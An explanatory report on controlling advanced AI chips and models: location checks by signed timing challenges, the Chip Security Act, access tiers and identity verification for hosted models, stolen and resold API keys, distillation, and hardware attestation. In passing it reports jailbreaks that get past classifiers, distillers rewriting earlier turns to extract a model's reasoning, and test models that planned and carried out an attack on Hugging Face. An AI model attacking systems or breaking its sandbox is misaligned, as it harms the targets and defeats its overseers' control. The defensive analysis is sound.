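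This is a real change, but its effect depends on details that Nvidia hasn't given. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has announced no start date and no method for establishing location in an audit. Nor has Nvidia announced a penalty for refusing. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's own cloud operation runs hundreds of thousands. It can cryptographically prove a chip's identity on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100s that vendors have openly sold in Shenzhen. For those chips, the report comes from ordinary software on a server that the customer controls, and a dishonest administrator could presumably feed that software false data.

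Requiring every chip at a site to report has one advantage over a voluntary tool, because an auditor then has a reason to visit when a chip stops reporting.

### Timing a chip's answer

A timing check runs between the chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. It is harder to fake because it relies on the speed of light instead of the owner's honesty.

1. Before the sale, the chipmaker records the public half of a key pair whose secret half is inside the chip.
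2. Once the chip is installed, the landmark server sends it a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file. Because the number was fresh, the owner can't have recorded the answer earlier.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

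The signal has to travel both ways, so the distance is at most half the delay times the signal's speed. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fiber, with at most 5 milliseconds each way, means the chip is within 1,000 km. A smuggler could use radio or satellite links, whose signals travel at close to the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a more cautious limit is 1,500 km.

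Suppose the chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the water from a landmark server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

| Round trip to Singapore | Limit in fiber | Limit in vacuum | What the answer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in Hainan or mainland China |
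| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Little, since a fast link could reach Shenzhen |

An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence, because a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A chip in Shenzhen can delay its answers to a server in Hong Kong so that it doesn't appear to be in China, but it can't answer a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. The useful rule is therefore to require an owner to show that a chip is close to where it should be, and to treat a failure as grounds for an inspection.

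Signing also takes time, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. The server can safely subtract only the shortest time in which any chip could sign. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and a smuggler can produce the signature in 1, the extra 4 milliseconds let the chip be 600 km farther away than the server calculates.

Landmark servers have to be fairly close to the chip. If the only one were in Tokyo, more than 5,000 km from Johor, the chip could be almost anywhere in China even if its answer were perfect. With several servers, the chip has to lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested a version of the check on rented chips and narrowed the position to 79 km for a B200 in a region with many servers, but only to 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest honest server was farther away.

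*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach that compares a chip's delays with past measurements and picks the most likely location. This can locate an honest owner's chip more precisely, because real cables rarely run straight. But a dishonest owner can shift the estimate by adding delay, so the simple upper limit on distance is better for enforcement.

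The method cannot locate chips while they are in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually take them. A chip that leaves Malaysia before anyone plugs it in never responds to a challenge. A deadline for each chip's first response would at least limit how long a theft could go unnoticed. Customers who keep their machines offline for privacy would need another arrangement, such as inspections.

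### When someone copies the key

The timing check locates whatever holds the secret key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, a cheap computer in Johor can sign the challenges while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The check passes because the answers arrive quickly with valid signatures. A relay in Johor that forwards each challenge to the chip in China would fail the check, because the extra journey takes too long.

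Extracting a key requires physical access and laboratory tools, such as an ion beam that cuts into the chip or a laser microscope. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to repeat the work 10,000 times, which would deter most. A software flaw that leaked the keys would be much worse, because smugglers could get them without this physical work.

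Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. In their test, parts of the GPU race to add to a shared counter, and their order varies from chip to chip. The server also sends a random seed that changes the race, so an old recording can't be reused. They ran the test ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, for 480 runs in total. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

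Twenty-four chips is a small sample, and nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints survive shipping, ageing and changes in temperature. The bigger problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would correspond to a distance of more than 4,000 km. The method would need to become much faster or steadier to locate a chip as well as identify it.

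### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks a legal duty. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The later version gives companies more choice. It would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026. A company could comply through facility inspections, sworn statements or chips that signal their position when they come online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Chipmakers would also have to tell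 the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The bill would let officials learn where a chip is but would not let them disable it.

The choice of method is the most important part of the bill. The Super Micro defendants allegedly produced false paperwork and a fake datacenter, so a rule that accepted sworn statements would do little to stop people like them. If the Commerce Department lets companies choose the method, those with something to hide will presumably choose sworn statements. Signals from the chip are the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that they are also the cheapest.

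The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it and two other export bills in the final package. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little. When she reported this, Congress had not yet published or passed the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century.

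### Chips that report or limit their own use

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the act, wants to go further. His original idea, which he described to Reuters in 2025, was to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that he plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and make the chip verify that licence before it could connect.

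A chip could track its own computation and stop after a set number of operations or days until it received a new licence signed by the regulator. A smuggled chip would then eventually become useless even if nobody found it. Location checks alone would not do this. But the licence requirement would also stop the chips of a legitimate user, such as a hospital, if the regulator's server failed or a political dispute delayed the renewal.

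A milder proposal is to measure how busy a chip is without learning what it is computing. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to do this without trusting the chip's firmware or the server around it. The tester sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer takes longer.

A tester can use four kinds of puzzle to check a chip. The first has the chip search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which keeps thousands of threads busy but takes the tester only one hash to check. The second is a chain of squarings that the chip has to do in order, so extra hardware can't speed it up. The third multiplies large matrices, which makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. The fourth tests whether data is in the chip's own memory by having the chip hash it, which is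 slower if the data is stored anywhere else.

The pass mark is the longest acceptable average time. If it is two seconds per puzzle, a chip that averages 1.8 seconds over many rounds passes, and one that averages 2.6 seconds fails. The memory test also relies on timing. Each AMD chip that ran Kimi K3 held 191 GiB of weights in 288 GiB of memory, which left 97 GiB free. A puzzle that needed 150 GiB would have to spill into slower memory, and the tester could tell from the delay that something else was taking up the space.

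Monfared and colleagues found that timing shifts and memory delays revealed patterns of use, but they describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proof. The puzzles also use a lot of power and take time from paying work. A late answer doesn't show whether an accelerator is training a language model or ranking videos, and the rental rule's recommender exception depends on that distinction.

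### The case against, and the replies

The industry first argued that location tracking couldn't be done. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it would take entirely new technology and be easy to spoof, according to Semafor's reporting in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

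The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100s. It also objects to the trade associations' demand that someone validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it, because nobody can do that without deploying it. Supporters have largely won this argument, now that Nvidia is requiring foreign neoclouds to run its own tracking tool. The point about spoofing is partly right, because a copied key defeats the check, but the check would still be worth having if it made smuggling slower and more expensive.

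The fear of remote shutdown deserves more weight. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers". Supporters answer that the bill contains no kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that an earlier draft barred features that could disable a chip without due process and left measures such as throttling to a later study. That is a good answer for this bill, but Foster's plan for licences shows that some supporters do want chips that can be prevented from running, so foreign buyers have reason to wonder what will come after it.

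Critics also warn that tracking would open new ways to attack datacenters. A service that collects the location and condition of every chip would certainly interest foreign spies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already send out data on temperature and power, and that adding location takes little technical change. A timing check needs only a random number and a signature, so a government worried about security could require that check and leave detailed monitoring optional.

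Nvidia could also lose sales over location checks, because customers in places like Malaysia or Brazil may not want a US company or agency following their equipment. Some might buy from an American rival that doesn't track its chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to prefer a law that binds all chipmakers over a policy that binds only its own customers. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips, but that argument is less relevant here because it is about bans on selling to China, and a location check doesn't forbid any sale.

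## Deciding who may use a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model never handle an accelerator, so chip export rules and location checks barely affect them. They only need a login that the host accepts. But every request goes through the host's servers, where the host can refuse it, so hosted models are much easier to control than rented chips.

### One request on Amazon Bedrock

Suppose an analyst at a power company finds a flaw in its billing software. She wants help from Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American developer Anthropic, which her company uses through Amazon Bedrock.

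Her program signs the request with a secret key that belongs to a role, a named set of permissions in the company's AWS account. AWS checks the signature to establish who is calling, and then checks whether the role may call this model. The company's own administrators grant that permission. If they haven't, the request fails with an error like "no identity-based policy allows the bedrock:InvokeModel action", which a customer posted in *Bedrock IAM Permissions Help*. Head office can also set rules for all the company's accounts at once. AWS points out that a rule blocking every model except an approved few works better than a list of banned ones, because someone would have to update the ban list whenever a new model came out.

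The account also needs permission to use the model, which is a formality for most models. For Anthropic's models, the company submits a first-time-use form, and AWS then takes up to two minutes to set up the subscription. After that, according to AWS, no role in the account needs purchasing permissions to call the model, so only the company's own rules stop an employee from running up a large bill. Access to the strongest models has been more restricted. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview arrived on Bedrock in April 2026, only organisations on an allow-list could call it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Some models are also unavailable to accounts whose data-retention settings don't meet the developer's terms.

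The next factor is the region, the group of datacenters that will do the work. A customer can keep a request in one region, let AWS route it within a geography such as the EU, or let it run anywhere in the world. Not every model is available in every region. Mythos Preview, for example, was only in Northern Virginia. AWS then applies a quota, usually a limit on tokens per minute. A request over the quota fails but will probably work a minute later.

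The content of the request matters only at this point. Fable 5.2 runs with classifiers, programs that sort requests into allowed and blocked. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, they block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). A weaker model then answers the blocked request, Claude Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, AWS charged only the Opus price for such answers. Fable will normally help the analyst if she asks how to patch the flaw, but if she asks for a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, Opus 4.8 will probably respond, and it may refuse.

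Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosted models, follow much the same sequence. Google ties access to a project instead of an account. On Foundry, the customer deploys a model under its Azure subscription and then calls that deployment.

| Check | Who decides | How a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The cloud | The request fails at once as unauthenticated |
| Role permission | The customer's administrators | An error names the missing permission |
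| Right to the model | The cloud, and the developer for restricted models | Access denied, or the model appears as unavailable |
| Region | The cloud and the developer | The model isn't offered there |
| Quota | The cloud | A throttling error that goes away |
| Safeguards | The developer | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |

The cloud's checks identify the caller but don't examine the content of the request. A classifier that examines only the content can't reliably distinguish a hospital's security team from an attacker, since both may request an exploit in the same words. Access tiers combine the two by loosening safeguards for verified customers.

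### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable, with the classifiers on. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

The arrangement has little effect on ordinary users outside the blocked subjects. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The difference matters a great deal in security, where Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a test.

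Offering one model under two names lets Anthropic sell its best model to everyone without first having to trust every user. The weakness is that the public is already using the dangerous model, so anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, has something close to Mythos without applying for access. The arrangement therefore works only as well as the classifiers do, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to make them too strict.

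Business customers outside the verification programs can get limited access to Mythos 5.2's security skills through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan code, track changes and follow up on fixes. Anthropic designed the form in which customers receive the results, which makes the model's skills harder to use for attacking someone else's server.

### What Anthropic asks of applicants

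Anthropic began in April 2026 with an invited group, Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. In June, US export controls cut off users' access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic later widened access again. On October 6, it announced that security professionals could apply for three tiers of access (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

| Tier | Meant for | User limit | Target for a decision |
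|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testers of critical systems such as power grids and flight software | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, so a lone researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now use a model that in April was only for invited organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the tiers differ in how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards.

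An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and that it replaces its API keys, the secret strings programs use to log in, at least every seven days.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either has to be at least a year old, advertise its testing services, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test beforehand. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every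 organisation together with the US government. The power company in the example would most likely get Defense Access, because running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for the top tier.

Some of these conditions depend on applicants telling the truth. Red Team applicants, for example, attest that they run background checks on staff, which a dishonest firm could falsely claim. Software enforces other conditions, making them harder to fake. Anthropic's console counts the users in the two upper tiers, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Some uses remain forbidden in all tiers, including large-scale data destruction, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) and extortion.

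Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to work for clients has to register each service separately. Its clients may receive finished work that its staff have reviewed, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. If it did, each product would need its own way of verifying users, or the original check on the company would do little to control who uses the model.

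Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider apply to Anthropic rather than to the provider, and prove that they control their cloud account by running a command in it. Access then takes about five more business days to start. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the program requires by default. Until it does, Bedrock customers generally need an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules, and many don't have one.

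Biology has a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic was setting up with the US government in August. It was by invitation only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but researchers can now apply. OpenAI has published the conditions of its own biology program, which requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply for their colleagues and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A marketing agency that wanted help with virology would fail the last condition even if all its documents were genuine.

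*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that access decisions should build on the vetting that universities and laboratories already do through hiring, training and ethics review. It proposes following banks, which check a customer's identity at the start and then monitor the account. Both steps are needed because identity checks miss a researcher who slowly drifts into misuse, and monitoring alone doesn't show who is behind the misuse it catches. The argument is sound, but a scheme that relies on institutions will suit their members better than independent researchers.

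### OpenAI's switches

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company applies to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security work. The company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking firm, contacts it to verify the business. OpenAI then does its own review and tells the company whether it qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both.

Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular staff or for an internal project. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT login must also switch it on themselves before making a request. This is fussy, but it means that looser safeguards apply only where somebody has chosen them. A chatbot that the same company runs for its customers keeps the standard safeguards.

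The Blue tier is for work such as sorting reported flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier is for authorised attacks and research into new vulnerabilities, and individuals generally can't apply for it. The effect of each tier also depends on the model. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users, but loosens those on GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, only for Red users. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red access and a further approval, and by default users can call it only from network addresses they have registered.

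Fortune (2026) reported before Astra's launch that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI has reason to hold these back, since its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was also recovering from an incident in July, when models it was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

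Daybreak on Bedrock still requires OpenAI's approval, and the model names OpenAI lists for it there belong to the older 5.6 generation. When OpenAI expanded the scheme in April, it said it was careful with other companies' platforms because it can see less there about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

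### Mythos in GovCloud

On November 30, 2026, Mythos 5.2 became available through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud (US), a set of regions that AWS runs for government work and staffs with US citizens. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) describes GovCloud as the first region where approved customers can use Mythos with data covered by ITAR, the US rules on military technology. An agency's account owner or administrator applies through the same Cyber Verification Program as other applicants.

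The region limits where the data goes and who runs the machines, and verification limits which of the region's users get the looser model. An agency that already has a GovCloud account therefore doesn't get Mythos automatically.

Human review is harder for customers with sensitive data, because they often can't let a model developer's staff read their prompts. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS employees do the review inside AWS and the developer sees nothing. This should make it easier to admit agencies that handle such data.

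The case for admitting them rests on results from the earlier limited program. Some of its members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the company says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from the participants, and finding a vulnerability does not fix it, but even a tenth of that number would be a lot of vulnerabilities to leave for someone else to find. Foreign governments, including allied ones, have to use the program's other routes.

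### Stolen and resold access

All of these checks treat whoever holds the key as the customer. If a thief has the key, AWS or Microsoft sees a valid signature from an approved account, and the thief gets that account's tier of access.

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of collecting customers' leaked credentials from public sources, using them to get into accounts on its Azure AI services, and selling the access. The resellers also altered what the services would do and gave buyers instructions for making harmful material, including fake intimate images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers in the network. The customers whose keys leaked had passed Microsoft's checks honestly, so stricter checks on new customers would not have helped.

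A bigger market has since developed for people in China who can't sign up directly. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites May 2026 research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on "transfer stations", which openly resell Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. They keep prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits, splitting one subscription among dozens of users and paying with stolen cards. Whoever runs a station can read everything buyers send through it.

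On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking. According to CyberScoop's report on the warning, the attackers' tools include cheap open models and illicitly resold model access.

The first sign of a stolen key is usually an unusually high bill. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a reseller who uses a key for a billion tokens of prompts and 100 million tokens of answers each day costs its owner $12,000 a day. Other signs are calls outside working hours, from unfamiliar network addresses or to regions the company never uses, and a run of permission errors as the thief tries one model after another. A shared account appears to be one person working around the clock, in several languages, on dozens of unrelated projects.

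Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen key, which works for a week at most under Anthropic's seven-day rule. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys, and customers' programs will have to prove their identity again to get temporary ones. A registered network address is a stronger barrier, since a thief would have to break into the customer's network and work from there. Anthropic and OpenAI require these measures mainly from customers with special access. This makes sense, because a key stolen from an ordinary customer only gives access to a model the thief could have paid for.

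### Buying through a subsidiary

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, under the headline "OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups", that both companies were supplying Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of working with China's military. The sales were legal and involved no theft or false paperwork.

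They were legal because the US controls on AI software apply to named companies and named places. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026) explains that the rules in July blocked direct access to a handful of models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but did not ban Chinese-owned companies in general from using advanced AI. Being on the 1260H list didn't change that. The Singapore companies could sign contracts that their parent companies could not.

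OpenAI told the Financial Times that it blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, provided it can apply its safeguards and monitor what they do. It argued that a customer's nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access. Google said its tools are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, and conceded that borders do little to stop a determined user. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies or the foreign companies they own.

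OpenAI's position has some merit, because a subsidiary that buys openly gives its name and leaves a record, while one that OpenAI turns away may go to a transfer station, where OpenAI learns nothing about it. However, monitoring for misuse shows what a customer asks for, not where the answers go afterwards. In June OpenAI had suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it.

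Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to keep Chinese firms from using the most advanced models, wherever they log in. That would bring the rules for models closer to those for renting chips, which since November have depended on who owns and controls the customer. Alibaba rejects the premise and has asked a US court to remove it from the list.

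A developer can identify a subsidiary of a famous parent from the company register, the email domain or the name on the invoice. When ownership runs through several layers of companies, the developer has to look for indirect signs, such as a ten-person firm that uses as many tokens as a bank. Activity only during Hangzhou office hours is a poor clue for a Singapore account, because the two cities share a time zone.

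### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation needs no special access. A rival sends a strong model a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never gets the weights, but its model picks up some of the strong model's abilities, usually without the safeguards.

Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or fewer than 13 a day if they were spread over three months, which an ordinary office worker might make. A limit on each account's use would not have caught them. The price would not have been much of a deterrent either. At 1,000 tokens an answer and Fable 5.2's current rate, the answers would cost about $1.2 million.

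A developer has to look across accounts instead. Thousands of accounts that signed up in the same week, paid in similar ways and sent prompts built from one template are suspicious as a group, even if each account looks normal. Prompts that ask for the model's reasoning as well as its answer are another sign, because step-by-step reasoning is better training material. Neither sign proves who is responsible, and the attribution to Alibaba is Anthropic's own. Anthropic has also accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.

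Fable 5.2 has stronger defences against distillation. On most APIs, a customer's program resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a distiller can rewrite Claude's earlier turns to trick it into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic now prevents this for all API accounts. It says the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. After such a cut, a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges would still yield about 290,000 to 2.9 million, which might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill.

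This matters more when the rival publishes its weights, because access tiers then no longer restrict who can use what its model has learned. Verifying every customer would make fake accounts much more expensive, since 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 plausible identities. It would also require ordinary users, such as students who want help with an essay, to provide identification such as a passport.

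### What verification costs defenders

Developers have mostly kept self-service sign-up for ordinary uses and require verification for dangerous ones. An unverified customer can still use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The verification requirement burdens people whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Defense Access takes two days, which is tolerable. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more, plus about a week for Mythos on a cloud. That is a long time for a company already under attack, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. It is sensible to apply before anything goes wrong, but organisations without a dedicated security team are the least likely to think of it.

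Exclusion is worse for the people it affects. A testing firm that opened six months ago and has none of the accreditations can't get Red Team Access, however good its two founders are, and the founders can't get it as individuals either. Foreign organisations can apply, but a Brazilian grid operator seeking Specialized Access has to accept a review that involves the US government. Anthropic excludes anyone whose company has a Chinese owner. Some security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They have a point, because verified defenders have to ask permission and attackers don't. But the best closed models are still ahead of the open ones and attackers want access to them too, so the complaint is a better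 argument for admitting defenders faster than for dropping the checks.

Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with security blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, roughly three quarters of the old blocks were for security, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Of every 100 old blocks, about 45 would remain, 30 for security and 15 for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the old blocks were unnecessary, and some of the remaining ones may be too. Anthropic's figures don't include the share of all requests that the classifiers block, or how many of the blocks affect honest users.

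Anthropic accepted some of this on purpose. It released Fable 5 with a very broad block on biology because, it explains, the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the rules with outside experts to avoid blocking harmless uses. The early release seems reasonable for most customers, who got a better model sooner, but biologists had harmless work blocked in the meantime. Verification doesn't entirely solve the problem, since Anthropic warns that even approved security teams may be refused help with work that their tier allows.

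## Proving what a machine is running

Identity checks establish who a customer is, but not what the customer's computer is running. A developer that sends weights to a hospital's server wants to know that the server runs the approved software and nothing that copies the weights. A hospital that sends patient records to a cloud wants the same assurance about the cloud's machines. Either can ask for an attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on itself and its software.

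### A secret inside the chip

Asking a computer's software to identify itself proves little, because anyone who has replaced the software can make it return the expected answer. Attestation therefore starts from a root of trust that the machine's owner can't easily alter. In the usual design, the chipmaker burns a random number into one-time fuses during manufacture, and the chip derives a key pair from it. The private key, which the chip uses for signing, never leaves the chip. The chipmaker also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.

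CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form. The hardware decrypts it only when the power comes on, derives the keys from it and immediately erases the decrypted copy. Software can request a signature but can't read the key.

The factory is a weak point. CHIPS Alliance warns that production equipment might put the same secret into several chips, or swap in an attacker's key when the chip requests its certificate. Someone who copied the secret there could impersonate the chip for as long as the chip was in use, because nobody can renew an identity that comes from fuses. As a partial remedy, Caliptra lets the buyer burn in a random number on delivery. This changes the chip's later keys, so someone with the stolen secret can no longer derive them. A chip has only two slots for such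 numbers, and a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

### Secure boot and measured boot

When a chip powers on, it runs a small program from read-only memory. That program loads the first piece of firmware, which loads the next, and so on up to the operating system. Each stage controls everything after it, so an attacker wants to compromise the earliest stage possible.

With secure boot, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. With measured boot, each stage computes and records a hash of the next one before handing over control, which leaves evidence of which code ran. Many machines do both.

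The evidence matters because secure boot alone accepts any version the manufacturer ever signed, including old ones with known security flaws. An attacker can deliberately install one of these, which is called a rollback attack. Chips defend against this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. A remote party can also refuse an old version, but only if it can see which version is running.

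A machine doesn't need to keep a long list of hashes. It can fold them into a single register, R, which starts at zero. For each component, it computes

R(new) = H(R(old) followed by H(component)),

where H is the hash function. Suppose a server loads firmware A, then bootloader B, then kernel C. The final value of R depends on all three and on their order. If somebody changes one byte of B, the result is completely different, and there is no practical way to choose a C that brings it back. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choosing.

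Some chips also mix the measurements into their signing keys. In Caliptra, each stage's key depends on the previous stage's secret and a hash of the next firmware. The first of these keys also depends on whether anyone has unlocked debugging, which can let an engineer read the chip's raw contents. AMD's processors derive the key that signs attestations from the chip's secret and its firmware version numbers, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. A processor running old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign as if it were running the new version.

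### What the main designs cover

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is the oldest widely used root of trust. It is a small component, often a separate chip on the motherboard, that stores and signs measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a guide from an internet standards body, notes that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself. Other components supply them, so the signed measurements are only as trustworthy as the code that supplied them.

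A separate root-of-trust chip also has wires that an attacker can reach. CHIPS Alliance says that someone with reasonable skill can defeat the chip's checks by putting a small device on the connection between it and the memory that holds the firmware. This is the main argument for building the root of trust into the processor or accelerator, as Caliptra does.

Cloud companies have their own designs. AWS has a security chip that guards its servers' firmware, and it also offers isolated virtual machines called Nitro Enclaves, which can produce a signed document with hashes of the software inside. Google's Titan chip checks a server's boot firmware before the main processor starts and gives each machine an identity on Google's internal network.

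| Design | Where it sits | What it attests to | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Usually a separate chip on the motherboard | The measurements that other components sent it | The first code to take measurements |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon's servers | The software loaded into an enclave | Amazon, which also runs the machine |
| Google Titan | Google's servers | The machine's identity and approved boot firmware | Google, which is also the main user of the result |
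| Caliptra | Inside a processor, accelerator or other datacenter chip | The chip's firmware and settings, including debugging | The chipmaker, and honest measurements from the rest of the chip |

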